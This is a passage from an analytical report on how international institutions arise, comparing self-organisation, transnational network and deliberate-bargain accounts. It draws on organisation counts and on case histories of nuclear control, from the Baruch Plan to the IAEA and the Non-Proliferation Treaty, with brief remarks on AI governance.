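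However, the argument assumes that liberal democracy has spread everywhere, whereas in 2003 Wendt tried not to rely on democracy. Liberal democracies have also always lived with the contradiction, and most of their voters do not seem troubled by it.

Wendt also does not say how long a transitional form may last. The Swiss cantons kept a loose league for about five centuries, until French troops overthrew it in 1798, and formed a lasting federal state only in 1848, after a short civil war. Wendt could fairly call the old league transitional, but it lasted the whole lives of many generations, and a global federation that lasted as long would give cosmopolitans much of what they want.

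## Deliberate bargains between states as a third explanation

A third account of how international institutions arise holds that states create them deliberately because they expect to gain from them. Histories of gradual growth repeatedly include such decisions. For example, six governments signed the treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community, and the leaders of the G20 established the Financial Stability Board. The deliberate-bargain account is the simplest of the three, so the other two are useful only if they explain something it cannot.

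### What governments gain

Keohane (1984) gave this account its best-known form in *After Hegemony*. To answer realists from their own premises, he assumed that states are rational and selfish, and asked why such states would constrain themselves.

Keohane's answer starts from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. A buyer cannot tell a sound car from a defective one and therefore offers less than a sound car is worth. Owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, even when a sale would have suited both sides. A dealer with a reputation to lose can solve this problem. Governments are often in the buyer's position, because they cannot see whether a partner means to keep its word. Keohane concludes that secrecy can be a handicap in diplomacy. Other governments will discount the promises of a closed government, but they can judge what a leaky one intends, even if it may look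 disorganised.

Keohane's other starting point is Ronald Coase's argument that people can often settle conflicts without a central authority. Suppose a factory's soot dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the factory has every right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, and both end up $5,000 better off. If states could bargain like this, they would hardly need institutions. But Coase assumed settled legal rights, complete information and costless bargaining, and none of these exists in world politics. Keohane therefore argues that institutions are worth building because they partly supply these conditions.

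International institutions do least to establish legal rights, since a sovereign state can always overturn them. They do more to make bargaining easier. Once states have agreed on general rules, they need not renegotiate them for every new question. An institution that covers several issues also lets a government give way on one in return for a concession on another, which Verdier's antitrust officials could not do. A secretariat can also give all members the same information about who has kept the rules.

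This gives a selfish government some reason to obey even a rule it dislikes. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers want import quotas on nuts and bolts. If it broke the trade rules, it might lose foreign markets for its semiconductors. He relies little on formal retaliation, which members of the postwar trade agreement had authorised only once by the early 1980s, to little effect. Punishing a cheat is a burden each member would rather leave to the others. Loss of reputation works better because it falls on the offender without anyone having to organise it.

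### How quickly cheating must come to light

Information matters most where states can cheat in secret, and the earlier enforcement problem shows how much. Officials who expected to meet again had an interest in complying as long as the chance *d* of another round was at least one half. The same threshold applies if *d* is the weight a state gives the next period relative to the present one. If *d* is 0.8, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 8 today. But this threshold assumes that other states discover cheating after one period.

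Now suppose that cheating stays hidden for *k* periods, and that cooperation ends for good once the other side discovers it. The cheat gains 2 in each of the first *k* periods, by getting 5 instead of the 3 it would get for complying. It loses 2 in every later period, when both sides cheat and get 1 each. The gains are worth 2(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) today, and the losses are worth 2*d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*). The losses are at least as large as the gains if *d*ᵏ is at least 1 − *d*ᵏ, which means *d*ᵏ must be at least 0.5.

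| Periods before discovery, *k* | Lowest *d* at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

The quantity *d*ᵏ is the weight a state gives today to the period in which its partner discovers a violation. States therefore follow the rule without an enforcer only if that period matters to them at least half as much as the present. A government with a yearly *d* of 0.8 will comply if it expects discovery after three years (0.8³ is about 0.51) but not after four (0.41).

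Faster verification can therefore make up for impatience. States can do little to make a rival care more about the future, but they can shorten *k* by agreeing to inspections. The inspectors need no power to punish, because the other side can punish a violation by withdrawing.

The condition becomes stricter as the gain from cheating grows. If a state that cheated alone got 11 instead of 5, *d*ᵏ would have to be at least 0.8, so with discovery after four periods *d* would have to reach about 0.95. The calculation also assumes that a cheat's payoff falls to 1 once it is exposed. If a secret head start gave the cheat a permanent advantage, exposure would come too late to deter it, however patient it was. Inspectors would have to catch the violation before the advantage became irreversible, which for frontier AI would depend on how soon they could detect a forbidden training run.

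This arithmetic does not require a treaty. Keohane cites Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated game, in which cooperation can spread among selfish players if enough of them start by cooperating and then copy the other side's last move. Repeated dealings therefore fit self-organisation as well as they fit deliberate bargaining. An inspectorate fits deliberate bargaining better, because governments have to fund it and let its inspectors in.

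### Design as an answer to a problem

If states build institutions to solve problems, the form of an institution should suit the problem it is meant to solve. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) turns this idea into 16 conjectures about five features of institutions: who may join, how many issues the institution covers, how much a central body does, who controls decisions, and how easily the terms can change. The table gives the main conjectures.

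| Problem | Expected design | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| States are strongly tempted to cheat | Fewer members, more linked issues, a stronger central body | A US tariff on European wine would invite retaliation against American beef |
| States cannot see what others do | Central monitoring | The International Coffee Organization compiled importers' reports on exporters' shipments |
| States doubt one another's motives | Demanding conditions for entry | NATO requires applicants to meet political and military standards |
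| Nobody knows how the agreement will work out | Flexible terms, vetoes, shared research | For its first thirty years, the Antarctic Treaty could change only by unanimous consent |
| States disagree over who gets what | More members, more linked issues, flexible terms | In a wide trade agreement, a country that loses to one partner can gain from another |
| Many states are involved | A stronger central body, less control for each member | The European Union adopted more majority voting as it grew |

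Koremenos and colleagues measure the strength of the temptation by the lowest *d* that would sustain cooperation, as in the calculation above. This measure depends on the issue and not on how patient any particular government is. Following the political scientist James Fearon, they add that patience can make an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, because states that care a great deal about the future have more reason to keep the agreement but also more reason to fight over terms they will have to live with for longer.

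The conjectures sometimes conflict. Under them, membership should be small when states are strongly tempted to cheat and large when states quarrel over their shares, so an arms agreement with both problems cannot follow both. Its founders might sensibly keep the membership small and settle the quarrel by adding other issues to the agreement. But this flexibility means that someone who already knows how an institution turned out can usually find a conjecture to fit, so the theory is more convincing when it predicts a design in advance.

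Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, doubts that states have come to rely more on informal organisations because of changes in the problems they face. He calls such explanations "weak and incomplete". The antitrust network, for example, was informal largely because the United States did not want a binding regime.

### Bargains between unequal states

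In accounts based on power, the strongest states decide which problems an institution will solve and on whose terms. The best known is G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), which studies the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. Ikenberry argues that a victorious state could dictate to everyone else but may offer a bargain instead, because it knows its lead will shrink. The victor accepts limits on its own power, and weaker states accept an order that favours it. Weaker states get some protection against being dominated or abandoned, while the victor gets rules that may outlast its supremacy.

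Suppose a victor could dictate terms and extract 6 a year for ten years, then only 2 a year for the next twenty as its lead faded, for a total of 100. An institution that brought it 4 a year for all thirty years would be worth 120, if later years counted as much as earlier ones. The bargain would fail if a leader cared mainly about the next few years or expected its lead to grow, because it would then gain more by dictating terms.

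The weaker side in a bargain may have little freedom to refuse. Keohane recounts that during and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and increased its own control over Middle Eastern oil, so Britain had more to lose by resisting American plans for trade and money. Hobbes would still have called Britain's consent binding, since he thought that even a promise to pay off a thief created an obligation. Most people would say that Britain made a choice, but that the United States had limited its options.

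Gruber (2000) argues in *Ruling the World* that a state may join an institution voluntarily and still be worse off than before the institution existed. It stays in because the founders have "go-it-alone power", the ability to benefit from the arrangement even if others stay out. Gruber applies the idea to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

Suppose three countries each get a payoff of 3 from their existing trade. Two of them form a bloc that brings each of them 4, with or without the third. The third now gets 1 if it stays outside and 2 if it joins. It joins without being forced, but it would have preferred that the bloc had never existed.

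This example shows an ambiguity in the claim that states found institutions because they gain from them. Koremenos and colleagues maintain that over the long run states either gain from taking part or leave. The third country does gain compared with being excluded, but not compared with its position before the institution existed. So the fact that an organisation has 190 members does not prove that all of them wanted it.

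In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with a new insight into why states join institutions that they should resist by balance-of-power reasoning, but disagrees with him about why institutions have become stronger and more numerous. Go-it-alone power is strongest where the founders can keep the benefits to themselves and weakest where they most need a great power's restraint. For example, two countries can run a trade bloc without a third, but they cannot limit an arms race if the third is their main rival and keeps building.

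### Founding a rival

States dissatisfied with an institution may also found a new one, sometimes with private groups, to contest the rules or mission of the old one. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, call this competitive regime creation. The new body's rules or practices must conflict with those of the old one or change them significantly, so a second organisation that merely works in the same field does not qualify. The UN Conference on Trade and Development fits this description. Developing countries pressed for it in 1964 because they thought the existing trade rules favoured the rich.

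States can also move an issue to another existing institution, a strategy Morse and Keohane call regime shifting. NATO's members used their existing alliance to challenge the Security Council's monopoly on authorising force when they bombed Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's approval.

In Morse and Keohane's account, a challenge begins when a coalition cannot get what it wants within an institution and can pursue it elsewhere. Its threat to leave should normally win concessions. The coalition creates a rival institution only if the others do not believe the threat, or if someone with a veto blocks the concessions. Every such rival is therefore created deliberately, after an earlier negotiation has failed.

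*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that founding a rival institution can have long-run benefits. Because doing so is costly, it shows that the backers are serious, which can later push the two sides toward an accommodation. The paper supports this argument with a case from development lending. Whether China's World AI Cooperation Organization might have a similar effect is uncertain, though Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) classify it as competitive regime creation in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. Until the two sides reach an accommodation, rivalry adds institutions but gives none of them more authority over the states that disagree.

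### Does usefulness explain anything?

Critics can fairly object that explaining an institution by its benefits is circular. An observer sees an institution, finds something it is good for, and declares that this is why it exists. Keohane raises this objection himself, noting that private property may help people to coordinate, but that this does not refute Marx or Rousseau, who thought its inventors wanted to exploit others.

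Keohane considers two solutions. The first is natural selection, in which badly adapted forms die off, but he rejects it because states rarely disappear. The second is foresight. If the founders acted because they expected certain benefits, their expectations came before the institution and could cause it. Keohane explains the International Energy Agency this way. Oil-importing states founded it in 1974, after the previous year's oil crisis, partly to share supplies in an emergency. His explanation, like Wendt's, refers to a future result, but Keohane can point to people who had that result in mind.

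The reply succeeds only where there are records of what the founders expected. Koremenos and colleagues are less strict. They accept that states may discover good designs by trial and error, or move their business to whichever institution works best. For example, the countries that generate most patents deliberately took intellectual property to the World Trade Organization, which had better enforcement than the UN agency for the subject. But Koremenos and colleagues also say that their conjectures are compatible with evolution in which states benefit from a good design unwittingly. If so, a good design is not evidence that states chose it deliberately, and the theory can't be distinguished from self-organisation. They also define institutions as explicit, negotiated arrangements, which excludes any that grew up without negotiation. Keohane's requirement of foresight is a better test.

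A second objection is that many useful institutions never form. Keohane agrees, and points out that even Romeo and Juliet, who wanted exactly the same thing, died because a message went astray. Founding an institution is especially hard because states must reach the first agreement without the institution's help. Doing so may take a dominant state, a sudden crisis or a small group of governments that can watch one another closely.

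Keohane borrows a model of cartels from the economist Oliver Williamson to show why institutions can nevertheless last. In the model, cooperation can settle at a high or a low level, and it takes much better conditions to reach the high level than to stay there. This could explain why the United Nations has outlasted the circumstances of its founding in 1945. The model also narrows the theory's claim, since usefulness alone is not enough to predict which institutions will appear, or when.

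The third objection is that interests change. Tallberg and colleagues describe research on campaigners who spread new norms and on international organisations that teach their members to accept them. If a government's aims come from such sources, a theory that starts with those aims leaves out how they formed. Wendt made a similar criticism when Koremenos and colleagues invited him to comment on their project, arguing that it neglected rival and "deeper" explanations.

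Keohane replies that rational choice theory was never meant to establish what people want, only to predict what they will do once that is known from other sources. Experts might persuade governments that a danger is real, or a humiliated nation might insist on equal status, and the resulting institution would still be a bargain. This defends the theory well for a single negotiation but less convincingly for a series of them. When the six members of the Coal and Steel Community bargained again in 1957, several years under the first treaty had partly shaped what they wanted.

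## What each account predicts, and what counts of organisations show

The three accounts make some different predictions about a new international institution and some of the same ones. The last column of the table marks the shared predictions, which cannot be used to tell the accounts apart.

| | Self-organisation | Transnational networks | Deliberate bargain | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Growing danger under the existing order, such as deadlier wars | A practical problem that officials or experts keep running into | A gain that governments can get only together, often obvious after a crisis | Partly: all three allow for a crisis |
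| First movers | Threatened or excluded states, which need not want the final result | Officials, experts and campaigners | Political leaders, usually of the strongest states | No |
| Initial form | Whatever restores calm for a time | Informal contacts, later perhaps a charter | Formal or informal, as the founders prefer | Partly: all three allow an informal start |
| Membership | Spreads until it includes everyone | Starts with willing agencies and grows | As large or small as suits the founders | Partly: all three allow growth |
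| Enforcement powers | Weak at first, a monopoly of force in the end | Borrowed from national agencies and courts, and may grow with use | Fixed by the founders, and grow only if members agree again | Weak early powers are shared, later growth is not |
| Reversibility | Setbacks are temporary | Habits and contacts make the institution hard to undo | Members keep it while it is worth the cost | Partly: all three allow setbacks |

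A body that began after a war, with few members and no power to punish anyone, could therefore have come about in any of the three ways. It is more useful to know who acted first and whether informal bodies usually become formal. Failures also matter, because Wendt expects the world to recover from any setback and continue, whereas Keohane's theory allows members to abandon an institution for good.

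### Who designs formal organisations

Most statistical work on these questions uses a dataset that Michael Wallace and David Singer built to study whether international organisations affect war, and first described in 1970. Jon Pevehouse and colleagues maintain the current version, the Correlates of War Project's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, which records each organisation's member states between 1815 and 2014. It covers 534 organisations, according to the documentation of *igoR*, a software package for searching the data. Each has at least three member states, a founding treaty, and a secretariat or some other sign of permanence.

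The treaty requirement limits what the data can show about origins. If regulators worked together for twenty years before their governments signed a treaty, the dataset dates the organisation from the treaty. The coding rules therefore make every organisation in it appear to start with an agreement between states, as the bargaining account predicts. Roger and Rowan (2020) point out in *Analyzing International Organizations* that the dataset also leaves out bodies that existing organisations created, such as the United Nations Environment Programme.

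For the book chapter *The Making of Global Governance*, the political scientist Tana Johnson drew a random sample of 180 organisations from a standard yearbook and found that staff of existing international organisations had helped to design 65 per cent of them. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the true share is very probably a majority. Johnson found no such cases before 1945. The share was about 40 per cent in the late 1940s and between 55 and 80 per cent in each decade from the 1950s on.

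One of her examples is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Staff at the UN Environment Programme set out to create such a body in 1985, against the wishes of the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states. Two years later the Reagan administration itself drafted a plan for one, and other governments quickly approved the plan.

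Johnson's finding is good evidence for the network account's prediction about first movers, with some qualifications. Helping to create an organisation could mean writing the plan or just providing secretarial services while governments negotiated. States took part in every case in the sample, even if they sometimes only approved what the staff had prepared. The staff were international civil servants, not the national regulators and judges whom Slaughter studied, and they had jobs because governments had already founded other organisations. So the finding better explains how institutions multiply than how the earliest ones began. Existing organisations helping to create new ones is a form of positive feedback, which also fits the self-organisation account.

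*International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (Johnson and Urpelainen, 2012) argues that governments let these officials shape an organisation's design to their own advantage because governments need their expertise, and the officials would not put much effort into the design otherwise.

In 1993, for example, donor countries decided that a single body should take over the AIDS programmes of six international agencies. The agencies condemned the idea, but the donors still asked them to design the new body, UNAIDS, and the agencies gave themselves permanent seats on its board. Johnson and Urpelainen also found that organisations states had created without help from existing agencies tended to be political forums, which need little technical knowledge.

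This kind of influence has limits. In a statistical test, Johnson's *Looking beyond States* (2013) found that international staff were more likely to take part when a subject required expertise and was remote from "high politics", the issues that directly affect a state's survival. Liu's *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (2026) argues that staff also choose new subjects to attract the most powerful member's money and attention. If so, officials may start an initiative and a great power may then decide whether to support it, which is close to what the bargaining account would predict.

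### Dead organisations and zombies

Many international organisations die, despite their reputation for permanence. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations*, traced 561 formal organisations created between 1815 and 2006 and found that 216 of them, nearly two in five, no longer existed in 2016. Death rates were highest in the 1930s and 1940s, and also rose around the First World War and the end of the Cold War. Organisations were at greater risk if they were young, had few members or lacked a strong central structure.

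This appears to support the bargaining account, since wars and depressions change what governments want and what they can get. When Germany withdrew from the commissions that managed traffic on several European rivers in 1936, those for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube never met again. But the Rhine commission survived Germany's withdrawal and still exists. An organisation's death also does not always end cooperation, since nearly half of the dead organisations had a successor or merged with another body.

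Security organisations were more than twice as likely to die as technical ones. Two of the accounts can explain why technical bodies last, one because experts build durable working relations and the other because members have little to gain by cheating. The result is harder to explain with Wendt's theory, in which the failure of one security arrangement should lead to a stronger one, as when the United Nations followed the League of Nations. Security organisations that die usually have no successor, while technical ones often do.

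*The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, a much lower rate than among minor ones. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly* reports that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that organisations tend to survive the departure of their region's dominant state. Many of these states later return, often after the organisation has made reforms, as one would expect if they had left as a negotiating tactic. The organisations may also survive because dominant states mostly leave those strong enough to manage without them.

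An organisation can also survive without achieving its purpose. *Life, Death, or Zombie* (Gray 2018) studied 70 organisations set up to free trade among their members. Gray used a standard economic model to predict how much the members would trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and links such as a common language or border. She counted an organisation as alive if it met regularly and its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a zombie if it kept meeting but they traded less. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

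The measure can underrate an organisation that has taken on other work. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little to liberalise trade after its founding in 1975, but it turned to security in 1990 and built what many consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Still, the number of zombies is hard to reconcile with the idea that states design institutions rationally and will renegotiate or close the ones that fail. Keohane's version of the theory fits the evidence better, because keeping an old organisation may be easier than founding a new one.

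Gray found that organisations were more likely to be active if their staff could make policy independently and their headquarters were somewhere able people wanted to live. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly well off. As poverty and crime there worsened, it struggled to fill senior posts. International officials therefore seem to matter a good deal to whether an organisation works, which the network account would predict and theories of the founding bargain tend to overlook.

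### Informal bodies

Many of the most important meetings between governments take place outside formal organisations. In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) identified 149 bodies in which leaders, ministers or other senior representatives of at least three states meet repeatedly without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. They searched yearbooks, diplomatic sources and lists of summits, and their count includes the Concert of Europe, which began in 1815, and the G20. Growth in the number of formal organisations slowed in the 1990s, but informal bodies have multiplied since the 1980s.

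Security is the main concern of 32 per cent of the informal bodies but only 4 per cent of the formal organisations. One such informal body is the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose 35 members follow a common policy on missile exports without any legal obligation to do so. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal had expected states to create stronger central bodies where the temptation to cheat was greater. Snidal now accepts that the data challenge this theory. He and Vabulas suggest that governments avoid formal bodies in security to keep their secrets and their freedom to act.

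These are still deliberate bargains, so the finding counts against one theory of how states design institutions, not against the bargaining account as a whole. It counts more strongly against Wendt, whose world state requires binding authority over the use of force, because states have been particularly reluctant to accept binding arrangements in that field.

The later history of informal bodies is a better test of whether loose cooperation grows into something stronger. By 2017, 94 of the 149 bodies were still entirely informal, and 19 had ended without a replacement. The other 36 had become more formal, but only 11, or 7 per cent of the total, had acquired both a treaty and a secretariat. The full change took more than twenty years on average, and 122 years for the Inter-American system that became the Organization of American States.

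Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organisation that became informal, so when bodies change, they become formal, as gradualists expect. Most informal bodies have not changed so far, though more may in time, since those that are still informal were on average only 19 years old. Vabulas and Snidal excluded lower-level networks of officials, including most of the kind that Slaughter described, so regulators' networks may not become formal at the same rate as summits.

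Roger and Rowan use a broader definition, under which a body is informal if its founding agreement is not legally binding, even if it has a secretariat. They counted 217 such bodies, and 260 in the published version of their paper (2021). By 2005, informal bodies made up about a third of all active international organisations. The choice of definition can affect the results. Vabulas and Snidal found that informal bodies had 24 members on average and formal ones 37, whereas *The new terrain of global governance*, which uses the broader definition, found the two kinds similar in size.

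Roger argues that whether an international body is formal or informal depends largely on domestic politics. A government that faces strong domestic opposition may prefer an informal body because it can join without asking the legislature to ratify a treaty. Negotiators who already have wide discretion may also prefer an informal body because it preserves that discretion. If states disagree about the form, powerful states are more likely to get the one they want, as the United States did with the antitrust network.

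### From villages to states

Wendt looks at a much longer period. He cites Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 states today, though he acknowledges that "states" are hard to count that far back.

If the number fell from 600,000 to 200 over 3,000 years, it fell by about 23 per cent a century. At that rate, going from 200 states to one would take roughly another 2,000 years. Wendt first guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, and his later, more cautious guess was still far short of 2,000, so his prediction requires a much faster decline. Modern weapons might cause one, but we cannot infer from the long trend that they will.

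It is also doubtful whether the earlier part of the trend has much to do with the later part. Historians often put the world's population in 1000 BC at around 50 million. Divided among 600,000 communities, that is about 80 people each, so most must have been villages or bands. Much of the decline came from chiefdoms, states and empires absorbing such places, often by force. This is weak evidence about whether large states with armies and bureaucracies will give up their independence. It is closer to what we would expect if better weapons favour larger units than if a struggle for recognition ends in free consent.

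More recently, the number of states has risen, with more than 80 former colonies becoming independent since 1945. If the world lost states at the long-run rate, it would lose about 47 of its 200 in the next century and 36 in the one after, so decolonisation added about as many states as two centuries of consolidation would remove. Wendt mentions decolonisation as an exception to the trend, and he can also treat it as a step toward union by consent. But a process that creates states this quickly could keep their number from ever falling to one.

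A falling count also doesn't show where the fall will stop. The count would have dropped from 600,000 to 200 whether the world was heading towards a single state, a dozen large blocs, or roughly the number of states it has now.

Wendt's other evidence comes from the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman's 1997 computer models of states under anarchy. In these models, states on a grid can conquer their neighbours, and larger powers emerge from many local conflicts. To Wendt, this suggests that anarchy tends to develop in a particular direction. He acknowledges that Cederman's work does not test the struggle for recognition and does not explicitly claim that history has an end-state.

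This concession matters more than Wendt suggests, because if simulated states can grow larger without any desire for recognition, the growth of real states is not evidence that this desire drives history. The result of such a model also depends on whether conquered territory can break away. If it can, the number of states may settle where conquests and secessions balance, but if it cannot and no new states can form, the number can only fall or stay the same. The simulations therefore support the general idea of self-organisation, but not Wendt's version in particular.

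### Authority does not show up in the count

A count of organisations gives the United Nations and the International Sugar Organization equal weight. It also leaves out authority that moves into an existing body. When the European Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired in 2002, the count fell by one, although the European Union took over the Community's functions and had by then acquired far greater powers of its own. Creating a new forum with no powers would have raised the count again.

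Membership is not much better as a measure of influence. Roger and Rowan reran three well-known studies of how international organisations affect their members, including one on whether mixing with governments that respect human rights leads other governments to respect them more. The results depended on whether they counted formal organisations, informal ones or both.

Johnson examines power more directly by asking how well an organisation is insulated from its members. An organisation is harder to control if no single state can veto its decisions, it has several sources of money, and it seldom has to report to governments. The IPCC does well by this standard. Part of its money comes from two UN agencies, so the United States cannot easily cut off its funding. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration campaigned to replace the panel's American chair with an Indian economist, who won and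 immediately criticised American environmental policy.

But an organisation can be independent of governments without having authority over them. The United States has had little success in controlling the IPCC, yet the IPCC cannot make any country reduce its emissions.

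## How nuclear, banking and ozone institutions came about

Counts of organisations show little about how any one of them gained its authority, so the report also needs individual histories. Nuclear control, bank supervision and ozone protection each seem at first to support a different account. Nuclear weapons should drive states together if Wendt is right, bank supervisors formed one of Slaughter's model networks, and the ozone treaty looks like a deliberate bargain. Because these three cases were hand-picked, they can show whether a mechanism worked where it had a good chance, but not how often it works.

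### The atomic plan that failed

Scientists were the first to call for international control of atomic energy. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but the president mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 brought the idea into official policy. By January 1946 the United Nations had, with Soviet agreement, set up a commission to work out a system of control.

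The US government asked a group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to draft a plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, named after the two officials who oversaw the work, appeared in March 1946. The consultants had started by looking for a good inspection system, but concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard while countries ran their own atomic plants. The same plant can produce material for power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner intended. The consultants therefore proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any such plant run by anyone else would then be a clear warning, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

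President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the UN, and Baruch changed the consultants' version in several ways. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a very different proposal.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The international authority runs them | The international authority runs them | States keep them but may not make weapons |
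| Early steps | States set up the authority, and the US hands over its plants and bombs in phases | The authority surveys the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's | States ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months |
| Response to cheating | Other states get enough warning to act | Swift punishment, with no veto | National courts punish offenders, and the veto remains |

In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. He argued that Baruch was asking it to give up both, after which the United States could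 still back out and keep its bombs.

An example with invented numbers shows why the order of the steps mattered. Suppose a completed agreement would be worth 10 to each side, but the Soviet Union would lose 4 if it revealed its secrets and the United States then withdrew. If *p* is the probability that the United States will carry on, the Soviet Union should go first only if 10*p* is greater than 4(1 − *p*), or *p* is above about 29 per cent. The Soviet plan instead required the United States to destroy its bombs first. If the United States stood to lose 20 should the Soviet Union then refuse controls, it would need to be more than 67 per cent sure that the Soviet Union would accept them. Each government had proposed an order that put most of the early risk on the other. Smaller steps by both sides would have required less trust, and in November 1945 the American science adviser Vannevar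 Bush had proposed a gradual exchange that began with basic research.

The example assumes that both governments wanted an agreement, which is doubtful. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Many American officials expected the US monopoly to last for years and saw little need to hurry. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* goes further and holds that the plan's authors quietly intended it to fail. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude more cautiously that there were enough obstacles to defeat even a better-run negotiation. For example, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

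The UN commission approved its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote did not lead to an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Together, the two superpowers had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

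### A weaker agency gains inspectors

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. According to David Fischer's *Looking back*, Eisenhower wanted the agency to reduce the superpowers' stocks of bomb material, distribute that material to countries that needed electricity, make sure they used it peacefully, and share scientific information. Fischer, who worked for the agency from the start, recalls that when it opened in 1957 it had no prospect of doing any of these things soon. Competitive nuclear power was still far off, nuclear material was plentiful, and scientists had already revealed most of the secrets at a UN conference in 1955.

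The official expectations were mostly wrong, which is a problem for Keohane's view that the founders' expectations explain an institution. But governments also had other reasons for joining. According to Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Moscow hoped for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Poorer countries wanted reactors and training. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich found in *The Cold War, the developing world* that many of them fought hard against rules they saw as "atomic colonialism" and often clashed with uranium producers, while Americans and Soviets got on surprisingly well. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was therefore a deliberate bargain, though the parties wanted different things from it.

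IAEA inspectors started with very little power. Fischer (2007) recounts in *Nuclear Safeguards* that under the 1961 rules they had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The host government chose their point of entry and route, and could send officials to accompany them everywhere. The Soviet Union called the system a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries. India and its supporters accepted inspections only when they realised they could not get American civilian technology without them.

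In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly switched from opposing the agency's inspections to supporting them. Fischer attributes this mainly to Soviet worries about West Germany's nuclear programme, but also to better relations with the United States after the Cuban missile crisis and to the quarrel with China, which the Soviet Union had helped to build a bomb. The agency could soon inspect almost every type of nuclear plant, but only where a government or its supplier had agreed to it.

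The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 greatly extended this system. It recognised the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and put all their nuclear material under inspection. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to work toward disarmament.

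West Germany and Japan wanted to protect their industries from spying, so the inspection rules of 1971 normally gave inspectors access only to agreed points in plants that a government had declared. This left a gap, and in 1991 it emerged that inspectors had missed a large weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. It binds only the states that choose to accept it. The agency gained its powers much as the bargaining account predicts, through new agreements rather than the steady growth of habits among officials.

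### Danger or bargain?

Wendt could point out that a frightening weapon led the United States to adopt the boldest proposal for international authority ever to become American policy, and that rival superpowers later cooperated on a treaty. In a discussion published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the historian Leopoldo Nuti attributes this cooperation to strategic parity, which left each superpower vulnerable to the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a similar argument from writers who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. This supports Wendt's idea that more dangerous weapons can change what governments are willing to do.

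But the two superpowers used their cooperation mainly to restrain other countries. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the treaty depended on both coercion and consent. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed reluctant states to comply, which was feasible only because most states complied willingly in return for the benefits. Neither superpower had to open its weapons plants to international inspectors or give up its veto. The danger helps explain why they cooperated, but a bargain between them explains much better which states the treaty restricts.

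Wendt would expect such an unequal arrangement to break down eventually. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons, though more than 30 have explored acquiring them. The inequality has lasted more than half a century without pushing the great powers toward giving up control of their weapons. This does not refute Wendt, who allows for long delays, but it shows that strong states can use an institution to preserve their privileges.

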